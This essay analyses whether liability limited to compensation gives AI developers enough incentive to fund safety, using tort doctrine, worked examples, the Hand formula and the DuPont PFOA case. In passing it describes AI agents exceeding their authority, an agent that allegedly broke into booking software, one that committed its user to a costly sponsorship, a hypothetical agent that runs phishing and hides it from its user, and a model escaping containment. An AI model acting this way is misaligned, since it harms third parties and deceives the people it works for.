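# Whether compensation-only liability gives AI developers enough incentive to invest in safety

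## Damages, punishment and safety spending: the background

Liability law determines who bears the cost when one party's conduct injures another. It also affects how much companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) choose to spend on preventing injuries.

Suppose an AI developer has a new model ready to release. Its engineers want three more months of testing, a team to watch for misuse after release, and a later release date because in trials the model behaved in ways that nobody can yet explain. All of this costs money, and the delay gives competitors time to catch up. If the company releases the model without these precautions and it injures people, courts in many countries will make the company compensate victims for the losses they prove it caused, but will add nothing as punishment. People working on AI policy disagree about whether the prospect of paying this compensation gives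 the company enough reason to fund the testing, monitoring and delay. The question matters most for harms that are rare and very large.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI over harms, including wrongful death, that ChatGPT allegedly contributed to. AI agents, which act on websites and accounts on a user's behalf, widen the range of possible injuries. Axios also describes an incident in Australia in which a man wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his agent allegedly broke into the booking software and gave him another customer's spot.

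### The legal terms

The relevant law is tort law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that a tort is an act or failure to act that harms people or property in a way the courts recognise. A claimant who proves a tort can recover compensatory damages, which is money a court orders the wrongdoer to pay to make good the victim's loss. If an AI-driven delivery robot wrecks a parked motorcycle worth $3,000, the owner gets $3,000. Compensatory damages can also cover losses that have no market price, such as pain and suffering.

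Punitive damages are money a court awards a claimant on top of compensation, to punish and deter. American courts reserve them for especially bad conduct, such as when a developer's managers release a chatbot they know has been coaching teenagers in self-harm. In *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman Tool Group* (2001), the US Supreme Court treated them as "private fines".

A verdict against the carmaker Tesla included both compensatory and punitive damages. In 2019 a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, bent down to look for his dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. His car struck a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it, killing a 22-year-old woman and severely injuring her boyfriend. A federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible, Insurance Journal (2026) reported, and awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to the woman's estate and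 $23.1 million to the boyfriend. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, nearly five times the compensatory total. In a compensation-only system, where civil courts compensate for losses and generally don't award punitive damages, the same findings would have cost Tesla $42.6 million if the court had valued the losses in the same way. The trial judge let the verdict stand in February 2026. In July the Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), supported Tesla's appeal, arguing that the company had done nothing reprehensible enough to punish.

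Whether a company owes anything depends on the standard of liability. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine researchers who, while assessing a new model, prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages property across millions of machines. Under negligence, the owners of those machines have to show that a reasonable developer would have contained it better. They don't have to show this under strict liability, and the company pays even if its containment was excellent.

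Courts tend to ask fairly narrow questions about care. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) gives the example of an SUV that runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability, expects judges in AI cases to ask whether a developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built that sort of model at all. American courts may not go beyond negligence soon. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges who regard AI as useful to society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable under current law.

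Product liability is a separate set of rules for companies that sell defective goods. The claimant must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. In principle liability is strict, so a family whose household robot scalds a child because of a software fault could sue the manufacturer without proving that anyone there had been careless. In American practice, however, product liability has drifted back towards negligence for design defects and missing warnings, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). In those cases the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. Liability is still truly strict for manufacturing defects, where a single unit is made wrongly, but a flaw that comes from training is in every copy of a model and so looks more like a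 design defect.

Ramakrishnan (2026) finds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that no US state court has clearly resolved whether software on its own is a "product", and that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

A class action is a suit in which one claimant represents everyone similarly harmed, and the result binds them all unless they opt out. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024) explains that nobody sues alone when a claim is worth less than the cost of bringing it, but pooled claims can be large enough for lawyers to take the case in return for a share. For example, hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over a lost place in a fitness class, but if a faulty AI agent had bumped 200,000 people from their bookings, a single suit could cover them all. Critics object that a defendant facing one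 enormous claim may settle even a weak case because losing could ruin it.

One large class action against an AI developer concerned copyright, not safety. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement under which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for using pirated books in training (Associated Press, 2026). Several appeals have followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

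Fines differ from all of these because the money goes to the state, and a regulator can often impose one before anyone has been harmed. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), has been able to fine providers of AI models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026. A developer that breaks the EU's AI rules could therefore owe money even if its model has hurt nobody.

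### What safety spending is, and why there may be too little of it

A developer invests in safety whenever it gives up money, time or sales to make harm less likely or less severe. The most obvious example is testing before release, including red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find out how it fails. Weil also includes changes to a system's basic architecture, and research into alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside them). Van der Merwe and colleagues mention checks for dangerous capabilities and safeguards against misuse, and they suggest developers may also need to secure a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, against theft. Some of the most expensive precautions, such as postponing a launch by three months or deciding not to sell a risky feature, never appear in a safety budget because their cost is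 lost revenue.

Fear of lawsuits can also lead a company to do things that don't improve safety. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a developer worried about negligence claims might avoid investigating or writing down its model's risks, because the record could later help a claimant. That lowers the company's legal exposure but may leave the public in more danger.

Weil argues that a developer left to itself will spend too little on safety because its models can harm people who aren't its customers. Customers who have a bad experience with a model can switch to a competitor or ask for a refund, which gives the developer some reason to protect them, but strangers have no such leverage. Weil imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from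 the user. The developer gets its subscription fee and the user gets the profits, while people who never dealt with either of them bear the losses. Economists call such losses externalities. A company that ignores them will turn down precautions that would benefit society much more than they cost. Competition can make this worse, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, because one company's corner-cutting weakens its rivals' reasons to be careful.

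Benefits spill over to strangers as well. If a model speeds up medical research, its developer collects only a small part of what that is worth to patients. Ramakrishnan therefore argues that strict liability could push developers to hold back useful capabilities, because they would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Weil replies, in effect, that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, developers will still have strong reasons to build it after paying for the damage.

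### Two aims of liability

The Congressional Research Service lists three purposes of tort law: compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. The first two matter most for safety spending. Economists distinguish between them, although people often conflate them because a single payment can serve both. *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability*, an economic primer from Justia, describes a payment to a victim as a transfer that leaves society as a whole no richer or poorer. The efficiency gain comes from the injuries prevented when people take more care.

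A legal system can compensate victims well but deter harm badly. In the primer's example, companies that used asbestos before anyone knew of the health risks did not expect lawsuits, so they had no specific reason to take precautions, however much they or their insurers might pay out later. Insurance can have a similar effect when premiums do not rise with the risk, because victims are paid but the careless company bears little of the cost. No-fault compensation funds go further and pay victims quickly without establishing who was to blame. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a policy report on harms from AI agents, calls such funds the "net" and liability the "stick".

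Deterrence can also come without compensation. A heavy fine may lead developers to test more, but all the money goes to the treasury and the injured get nothing. Punitive damages fall somewhere between fines and compensation, since claimants receive the money, but on top of what they lost.

### Three countries

The United States, Germany and Japan combine these instruments differently. American courts can award punitive damages and hear class actions. Germany and Japan are compensation-only systems, where courts generally award no damages beyond compensation. Their procedures for group claims are also narrower, usually taking the form of a representative action, which an approved association brings for consumers. Germany applies the EU's product rules and AI fines, while Japan has no fines specific to AI. The best-known developers sell in all three countries, so they have to consider three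 sets of rules when deciding how long to test a model.

### From harm to precaution

For liability to change what a developer spends, a good deal has to happen in between. The incentive passes through six steps.

1. Harm. The model injures someone, or causes another kind of loss for which the courts give a remedy. Much of what AI might do falls outside this. American negligence law, for instance, covers purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, and damage to an election does not translate easily into anyone's personal loss.
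2. Claim. The victim notices the loss, connects it to the AI system and decides that suing is worthwhile. Someone whose bank login a criminal has stolen with a model's help may never learn that AI played a part.
3. Proof. The victim shows that the developer caused the loss and, under negligence, that it failed to take reasonable care. Several companies may point at one another here, among them the developer, the cloud provider and the deployer, which is the company that puts the model to use in a product or service.
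4. Award. A court sets the sum, or the two sides agree on one. Most viable tort claims end in a settlement, and if proof is costly or uncertain the victim will settle for less.
5. Payment. The developer or its insurer hands over the money, so far as they have it.
6. Response. The developer spends more on safety because it expects to pay for harm. It might also hire better lawyers, buy more insurance or keep fewer records.

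The company that saw unexplained behaviour in its trials has to decide before the first of these steps. It can rely only on its own estimates of how likely each step is and how much it would end up paying.

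## When paying for the harm is enough: the basic model

In the simplest version of economists' standard model of safety spending, a company that pays for exactly the harm it causes will spend as much on safety as is best for society. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits the economist John Brown with first proving this in 1973.

In the model, a company spends an amount x on care. An accident does harm H, and its probability, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. The probability multiplied by the size of the harm, p(x)H, is the expected harm. Society as a whole bears both the cost of the care and the expected harm, so the best level of care, x*, is the one that makes

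x + p(x)H

as small as possible. At x*, the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

If nobody can sue, the company pays only x and has no financial reason to spend anything on care. Strict liability adds a payment of H whenever an accident happens, which brings the company's expected costs to x + p(x)H. That is also society's total expected cost, so the company picks x*. If damages were higher than H, it would spend too much on care, and if they were lower, it would spend too little. A court doesn't need to know anything about safety engineering, because it only has to measure the harm.

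### A $50 billion accident

Suppose an AI developer can buy safeguards that cost $200 million a year. Without them, its model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion accident. With them, the chance is 0.4%. (These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.) The safeguards cut expected harm from $500 million a year to $200 million. They save $300 million and cost $200 million, so they are worth buying.

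| Yearly cost | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | $0 | $200 million |
| Expected harm | $500 million | $200 million |
| Total for society | $500 million | $400 million |
| Total for the developer under strict liability | $500 million | $400 million |
| Total for the developer under negligence | $500 million | $200 million |

A strictly liable developer that pays in full for the harm it causes saves a net $100 million a year by buying the safeguards. Under negligence it saves a net $300 million, because a careless developer faces the whole $500 million of expected damages, while a careful one pays for its safeguards and owes no damages even if its model causes an accident.

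In general, if courts set the standard of care for negligence at x*, the company minimizes its expected costs by spending exactly x*. Spending more gains it nothing, because x* is already enough to avoid liability. If it spends less, it has to pay for accidents, and its expected costs are at least x* + p(x*)H, which is more than the x* it would have spent on meeting the standard.

### The Hand formula

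The best-known method for setting the standard at x* comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug readjusted their lines. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but the man who should have been on board had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

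Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He wrote that the answer depended on the probability that a barge would break away (P), the injury it would cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who does not take a precaution is at fault if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that P must be the drop in probability that the precaution causes, since few precautions remove a risk entirely. For the AI developer, B is $200 million and PL is 0.6% of $50 billion, or $300 million, so leaving out the safeguards is negligent.

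Richard Posner, a judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, championed the formula as a way to achieve an efficient level of safety. He and William Landes used it to explain a case in which a golfer's stray ball hit someone outside the course. The chance of injury was tiny and even professionals sometimes slice the ball, so the golfer was not negligent. Weil accepts their arithmetic but asks who should bear the remaining risk. If careful golf still occasionally injures passers-by, he argues, golfers should consider that when deciding how often to play, and developers should consider it when deciding whether to build another course.

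### How much of the activity takes place

In the basic model, negligence and strict liability lead to the same level of care, but negligence leads to more risky activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of drivers who always take due care but sometimes hit pedestrians anyway. Under negligence they owe nothing for those accidents, so they will go for a drive even if the pleasure is worth less than the risk to pedestrians. Businesses that take due care can likewise leave accident losses out of their prices, so people take more taxis, for example, than they would if fares covered the full cost.

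In the notation of Shavell's later survey, the best amount of activity is the point at which one more unit brings a benefit of x* + p(x*)H, the cost of due care plus the expected harm that remains. Under negligence, a company that takes due care expands its activity until the benefit of one more unit has fallen to x*. Its activity exceeds the best amount by more when the remaining expected harm is larger.

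In the running example, the expected harm that remains after safeguards is $200 million a year. Suppose the developer expects its model to earn $300 million a year before paying for safeguards or damages. Under negligence, it makes $100 million after buying the safeguards, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, it would also pay for the remaining harm and lose $100 million, so it doesn't. If the model's value to society is also $300 million a year, strict liability gives the better result, because releasing the model costs society $400 million a year in safeguards and harm.

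Strict liability also encourages precautions that courts can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. An AI equivalent might be how long an engineer spends on a strange test result before signing it off. A court couldn't include that in a standard of care, but a developer that pays for every accident has a reason to get it right. Shavell (2024) considers this one of the main advantages of strict liability, and finds that the United States is the only country that confines it to uncommon activities. That restriction could be an obstacle to strict liability claims over AI, which is no longer uncommon.

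Negligence also does little to steer companies towards less dangerous activities. In one of Weil's numerical examples, precautions bring diminishing returns, and the formula requires more of them as the possible injury grows. Each additional $100 of required precaution comes with more than $200 of extra risk to third parties. A developer that chose a far more dangerous model over a modest one would have to spend more on safeguards, but other people would still bear much of the added risk.

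### What the result depends on

Paying for the harm gives the right incentive only under certain conditions:

1. All the victims collect. The safeguards cost two-thirds of the harm they prevent, so a strictly liable developer that expects to pay less than two-thirds of the losses saves money by going without them.
2. Damages cover every loss, including losses that are hard to price or that no individual can claim.
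3. The developer can pay. A $50 billion judgment would bankrupt many companies.
4. Under negligence, courts judge care correctly.
5. Managers respond to expected cost, even when the accident is unlikely to happen in their time.

If one of these fails, the result can be underdeterrence, meaning too little incentive to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

Court errors can lead developers to take too little care or too much. Suppose courts always clear a careful developer but find a careless one at fault less than 40% of the time. The careless developer then expects to pay less than $200 million a year, so skipping the safeguards is cheaper. If courts can't tell careful developers from careless ones, and both lose equally often, a developer buys the safeguards only if it expects to lose at least two-thirds of the time, the same threshold as under strict liability when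 some claims go unpaid. Weil explains that companies may take too much care when courts make only small errors, because a little extra spending makes a wrongful finding of negligence less likely.

Managers can also misjudge the risk. The textbook chapter *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability* notes that people who underestimate the probability of an accident take too few precautions, and people who overestimate it take too many. When the annual risk is 1%, experience does little to correct these mistakes. A developer that went without the safeguards for ten years would save $2 billion and have about a 90% chance of avoiding the accident in that time, so its managers would probably look sensible.

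An accident that leads to a lawsuit uses the time of lawyers and courts, on top of the harm. Shavell calculates that the injurer should therefore pay for the harm plus everyone's legal costs. By this calculation, compensation equal to the harm is slightly too low even if the other conditions hold, because it leaves out the victim's and the public's legal costs.

### Whether the market already rewards safety

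Legal costs can also be a reason to use liability less. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that companies often have good reasons to make safe products even without liability, because their sales may fall if their products hurt customers and because many products have to meet safety regulations. Liability may then add little safety, while getting a dollar to the victim of a product accident takes more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. They conclude that product liability is often unwarranted for widely sold products, though it may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak.

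How well the market works depends on what customers know. Shavell's 1980 article considers food poisoning in restaurants. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, one with a dirty kitchen loses business and liability is unnecessary. If they know only the average risk, they can't tell which restaurants are careful, so a restaurant that cleans up can't charge more for its meals and loses business to cheaper ones.

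AI customers are probably somewhere in between. A company that uses a chatbot every day will notice if it insults people, but it can't easily tell which of two models is more likely to help someone attack a power grid. In an article drawn from his 2012 paper *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, the economist Viscusi is generally sceptical of product liability. He points out that people tend to overestimate small risks of death, which should make them demand plenty of safety. But he accepts that they underestimate hidden risks, such as the benzene found in Perrier water in 1990.

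The more serious difficulty is that most victims of a $50 billion accident would be strangers to the developer, with none of a customer's leverage over it. For this reason, Weil limits his main case against the Hand formula to third parties. He would keep negligence for people who deal with the injurer voluntarily, since prices and contracts can reflect their risks. A developer that caused a disaster among strangers would surely lose customers too, but nothing ensures that the lost business would equal the harm.

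### Safety spending along the supply chain

Many people use AI through another company's product, so part of the pressure for safety reaches the developer through its business customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this with one provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The firms could be travel agencies with customer-service chatbots, for example. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers reputational damage or pays a penalty. In the main version of Tsoy's model, the provider pays nothing.

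The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm decides how much further training to do, and the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's investment in safety and k is the firm's own, both measured in training data. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because general training carries over imperfectly to a firm's particular task, and β captures how quickly accidents decline with more data. Better training shrinks the part of the cost that depends on b. The part in a stays however much anyone spends.

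Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The provider can also charge more for a safer model, but it may spend too little on safety because each firm it negotiates with keeps part of the gain. The firms would be better off as a group paying the provider to do more, but they negotiate with it separately.

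In an extension of the model, Tsoy makes the provider liable for accidents. If the law moves some existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety spending stays the same, because the provider raises its fee to cover the damages and everyone's profits are unchanged. If the law adds new liability, everyone has more to gain from preventing accidents, but the business becomes less profitable, which reduces what it is worth spending on safety. Total safety spending rises if training can prevent most of the accidents and may fall if it can't.

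These results don't apply to the $50 billion accident, because Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and looks at smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. Tsoy also assumes that safety problems cost little compared with the value of the business. The results do give some reason to think that developers will underspend on ordinary safety even where their business customers care about it.

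### Whether full compensation could be too much

The earlier example can illustrate Ramakrishnan's worry that strict liability could hold back useful models. If the model that earns $300 million a year is worth another $500 million to people who pay nothing for it, perhaps because it speeds up medical research, society gains $400 million a year from having it with the safeguards in place. Strict liability would keep it off the market, but negligence would not. This argument is about whether to release the model, and the safeguards are worth buying either way. Benefits to outsiders matter more when the precaution is a delay, because waiting three months also means three months without the model's help in medical research.

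Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to making developers pay when customers misuse their models. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball argues that making AI developers pay for everything people do with general-purpose intelligence would be like charging them for the harms of civilisation. He also fears that claimants will sue whichever company has the most money, and that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months while China catches up. He does not object to liability for a developer's own accidents, and says OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped during testing and started defrauding people.

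There is some evidence that heavy liability discourages new products. Viscusi and Michael Moore compared companies' liability costs with their spending on research and development. Low and moderate costs were associated with more research, and very high costs with less. Industries with a lot of new technology also had higher liability costs relative to sales, which Viscusi takes as a sign that courts dislike novel risks. He admits that cause and effect are hard to separate here.

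Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen were defendants in large groups of lawsuits, covering 215,483 cases. During the litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, the defendant introduced roughly 40% fewer new products in the affected category. Competitors in that category also introduced fewer, though the drop was smaller. Product introductions recovered soon after the litigation ended, and Galasso and Luo found no fall in patenting or in the company's other product lines. Devices introduced after the litigation had fewer and less severe reported problems than earlier ones.

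This is only partly reassuring for AI. A device maker with trouble over hip implants can keep selling pacemakers, but an AI developer may base most of its products on one or two models, so a slowdown in the "category concerned" could affect nearly everything it sells. Both studies also come from the United States, where companies face punitive damages, and Viscusi blames the size and unpredictability of those awards for some of the harm to innovation. Neither study shows that compensation alone would have the same effect.

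The race that worries Ball can also weaken liability, because a developer that thinks it must win this year will care less about damages it might have to pay much later. Suppose a developer would pay damages five years after paying for safeguards, without interest. A strictly liable developer that discounts future costs at 8% a year values the $300 million saving at about $204 million, so it still buys the safeguards, though narrowly. At 20% a year, the saving is worth $121 million and the developer goes without them. Under negligence, with courts that never make mistakes, buying the safeguards would let the developer with the 20% rate avoid the full $500 million, which is worth about $201 million today. It would buy them, but by a margin of less than $1 million.

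## Harms that never become paid claims

In the running example, a strictly liable developer buys the safeguards if it expects to pay for all the harm its model causes. If it expects to pay for only half, the safeguards save it $150 million a year, less than their $200 million cost, so it doesn't buy them, and society is $100 million a year worse off.

Negligence preserves more of the incentive to invest in safety. Without the safeguards, the developer expects to pay half of $500 million, or $250 million a year. Buying them eliminates that liability and, after their cost, leaves the developer $50 million better off.

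| Share of the harm the developer pays for | Damages the safeguards save under strict liability | Damages the safeguards save under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $300 million | $500 million |
| 70% | $210 million | $350 million |
| 50% | $150 million | $250 million |
| 30% | $90 million | $150 million |

At 30%, the developer skips the safeguards under either rule.

The advantage of negligence also depends on how courts handle causation. A claimant generally has to show that the harm would not have happened if the defendant had been careful. In the example, 40% of a careless developer's accidents would have happened even with the safeguards. If courts could identify those accidents and excuse the developer for them, it would be liable for $300 million a year instead of $500 million. It would pay only half of that, $150 million, so it would skip the safeguards under negligence too.

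A developer may pay for only about half the harm even if the law has no single large gap. Suppose 80% of the losses fall on people who realise that AI was involved, 80% of those losses lead to a claim, and 80% of the claims succeed. The developer then pays for about 51% of the harm.

### Noticing the harm and suing over it

Some victims never learn that an AI system harmed them. A rental applicant wrongly rejected by a screening program may assume the landlord preferred someone else. Others know what happened but not whom to sue. A family that pays a fake kidnapper who cloned their daughter's voice probably can't find out whose model made the recording.

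Many losses are also too small to sue over. *A View from Within the Fortune 500* (Simard 2014) gives the example of an insurer that wrongly rounds premiums up to the next dollar on hundreds of thousands of policies. No customer would go to court over a few cents, so the insurer can keep the money. Even losses in the thousands may not be worth a lawsuit. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. He couldn't afford it, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Suing the agent's developer would probably have cost him more than the €4,000.

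Simard cites an estimate that products are involved in more than 131 million injuries a year in the United States, while people file between 24,000 and 29,000 product liability suits, or about one for every 5,000 injuries. Most of the injured probably have no valid claim, as when someone cuts a finger with a knife that isn't defective, so the ratio greatly exaggerates how much wrongful harm goes uncompensated.

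### Proving fault and dividing the blame

Victims who do sue have to explain how the harm happened, which can be difficult with AI agents. Yao describes a coding agent that, in February 2026, wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly given it a broad assignment and did not read the post before it was published. Negligence liability depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and perhaps neither the operator nor the developer foresaw this attack. Some scholars respond that misbehaviour by agents is foreseeable in general, even if nobody can predict the details. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty to take care, but thinks it leaves open how to divide the fault.

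Yao proposes that courts rely on the log of what the user asked for and what the agent did to find where the agent departed from its instructions. This could help a good deal if the log exists and the victim can get it, but the company usually holds the log and may record less for fear of lawsuits. California's AB 316 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

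A negligence rule can lose its advantage when carelessness is hard to prove. If the developer is careless and expects to pay for only half the harm, its expected damages are $250 million. If it also has a 30% chance of convincing the court that it was careful, its expected damages fall to $175 million, and it saves money by skipping the safeguards.

Jurors may also blame the AI system itself, which can't pay anyone. To study how people assign blame, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans online to act as mock jurors in an experiment. Each read two of four short stories about accidental harm. The stories involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that a user passed on to a friend with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted a business's files.

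The participants first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again. In a third round, they learned some of the rules for converting fault into damages and saw how much money their percentages would produce.

In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one story, and they did so in 97 of the 389 verdicts analysed. In 71 of those 97 verdicts (73%), at least part of this fault went to the victim or the user in the second round. All of it would have gone to the deployer if participants had treated the system as the deployer's responsibility. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. In the second round,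 the same participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. On a loss of $100,000, the deployer's share would be $30,000, compared with $55,000 if it had taken on the system's fault.

The 73% includes people who scaled up the other three shares in proportion, which is reasonable. Without them, the figure is 27%, or 26 verdicts, less than 7% of all those analysed. Blame that arguably should have stayed with the company therefore moved to someone else fairly rarely. Such a shift could still be costly for the victim, because some American states award nothing to a victim who is at least half to blame, and states with the strictest rule award nothing to a victim who is at fault at all.

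When blame shifts to the user, the victim can also end up undercompensated, because users usually have less money than companies. Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any defendant who is partly at fault. One worry is that jurors would assign a little fault to an innocent company so that the victim gets paid. In the third round of an experiment, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a legal threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in a control group that learned only rules without thresholds. One participant who crossed a threshold raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which the deployer might have to pay everything.

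The participants worked alone from one-paragraph stories, while real jurors hear evidence and deliberate together. The researchers also treated the developer and the deployer as one party, because they expect the two to settle liability between themselves by contract. The results have little bearing on Germany or Japan, where judges decide civil cases without juries.

### Losses that courts do not count

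Some losses would go unpaid even if the victim could prove everything. Apart from purely financial or emotional harm, American courts often refuse to compensate people for mere exposure to a danger. Suppose a model helps someone release a toxic chemical in a town. The residents may need medical check-ups for decades, but in most American states they can't recover the cost unless they are already ill, as Shapira and Zingales (2026) note in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*

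Courts may also put a lower value on deaths than regulators do. Regulators start from what people will pay to reduce a small risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $910 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $9.1 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used in 2009. Courts often start from what the survivors have lost, such as income and support, so the death of a retired person with no dependants may cost the company very little. But awards vary widely, and the $19.5 million in compensation that the jury ordered Tesla to pay the young woman's estate was well above the EPA's figure.

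Suppose deaths make up half of the $50 billion in harm from the accident, or about 2,750 deaths at the EPA's value. If courts award $2 million for each death and compensate all other losses in full, damages come to about $30.5 billion, or 61% of the harm. The safeguards would then reduce a strictly liable developer's expected damages by about $183 million a year, which is less than they cost, so the developer would not buy them even if every victim sued and won.

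### DuPont's pollution

Claims can also come too late, since most legal systems set time limits for suing. Even a claim filed in time may cost the company little if the payment is decades away. Shapira and Zingales study a case in which delay and a low chance of detection together made it profitable to cause serious harm.

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont released PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, around its plant in West Virginia. By 1984 the company knew that PFOA was toxic, accumulated in human blood and had reached local drinking water. Its executives met that May to decide whether to stop using PFOA, reduce the emissions or carry on as before. They carried on and more than doubled production.

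Shapira and Zingales used internal documents from litigation to work out what these choices were worth to DuPont at the time. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which came to about $19 million in 1984 values. They compared this with DuPont's eventual payments, the largest of which were a class action settlement in the mid-2000s, worth about $457 million including a health study and medical monitoring, and a $670 million settlement with some 3,500 people in 2017. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on safe government debt that year, all the payments together were worth about $100 million. The 2017 settlement, 33 years away, accounted for only about $31 million of that.

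If q is the probability that DuPont would have to pay, polluting without the incinerator was the cheaper choice as long as

q × $100 million < $19 million,

which means a probability below 19%. For society, the incinerator was an obvious bargain. Shapira and Zingales put the health costs to the 70,000 people living nearby at $369 million, on deliberately cautious assumptions.

Nobody knows what probability the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales think it was below the break-even probability of 19%, because DuPont had to pay only after four unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took up a local farming family's case, and he obtained unguarded emails by DuPont's own lawyer. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to allow claims for medical monitoring. The claimants' lawyers then spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which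 allowed scientists to link PFOA to six diseases. If four independent events each have a 50% chance, the chance that all four happen is 6.25%. But there may have been other routes to a large payment, so the overall probability was presumably higher. The 19% figure also leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation, which would lower the break-even probability.

DuPont faced class actions, and some claimants won punitive damages. In a compensation-only system it would probably have paid less, so polluting would have been profitable even with a higher chance of getting caught.

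If a model suddenly caused $50 billion of damage, its developer could hardly hide it for 33 years. Slower harms, such as the effect of companion chatbots on teenagers' mental health, are closer to the DuPont case, because the company may hold most of the evidence and can choose not to look for more. When DuPont's scientists asked for money to study exposure to PFOA in 1991, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A long delay weakens the incentive to invest in safety under negligence as well as strict liability. At DuPont's discount rate, a 33-year wait would reduce the present value of the $500 million a year that a careless developer faces in the example to about $23 million, far less than the safeguards cost.

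Shapira and Zingales suggest changing the rules on the interest courts add to damages for the time before judgment. Charging interest from the date of the harm, at the company's own discount rate, would remove the gain from delay but not the gain from escaping detection.

### Joining small claims together

A class action joins small claims into one suit, so it can recover some of the losses that nobody would sue over alone. Suppose the developer in the running example pays for half the harm, and class actions then make it pay for two-fifths of the rest. It now pays for 70% of the harm, so under strict liability the safeguards save it $210 million and it buys them. Punitive damages could have a similar effect by raising the award in the cases victims win.

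Fitzpatrick (2022), in *Do Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing?*, found five studies in which the threat of class actions improved companies' behaviour and one that suggested the opposite. A trial lawyers' endowment supported his review. In the oldest of the five studies, economists used the price of white bread in American cities from 1965 to 1976 to look for secret price-fixing by bakers. A larger federal enforcement budget made no difference to prices until 1972, but was associated with lower prices after that. The economists attributed this change to the arrival of class actions, whose settlements were almost ten times as large as the government's fines.

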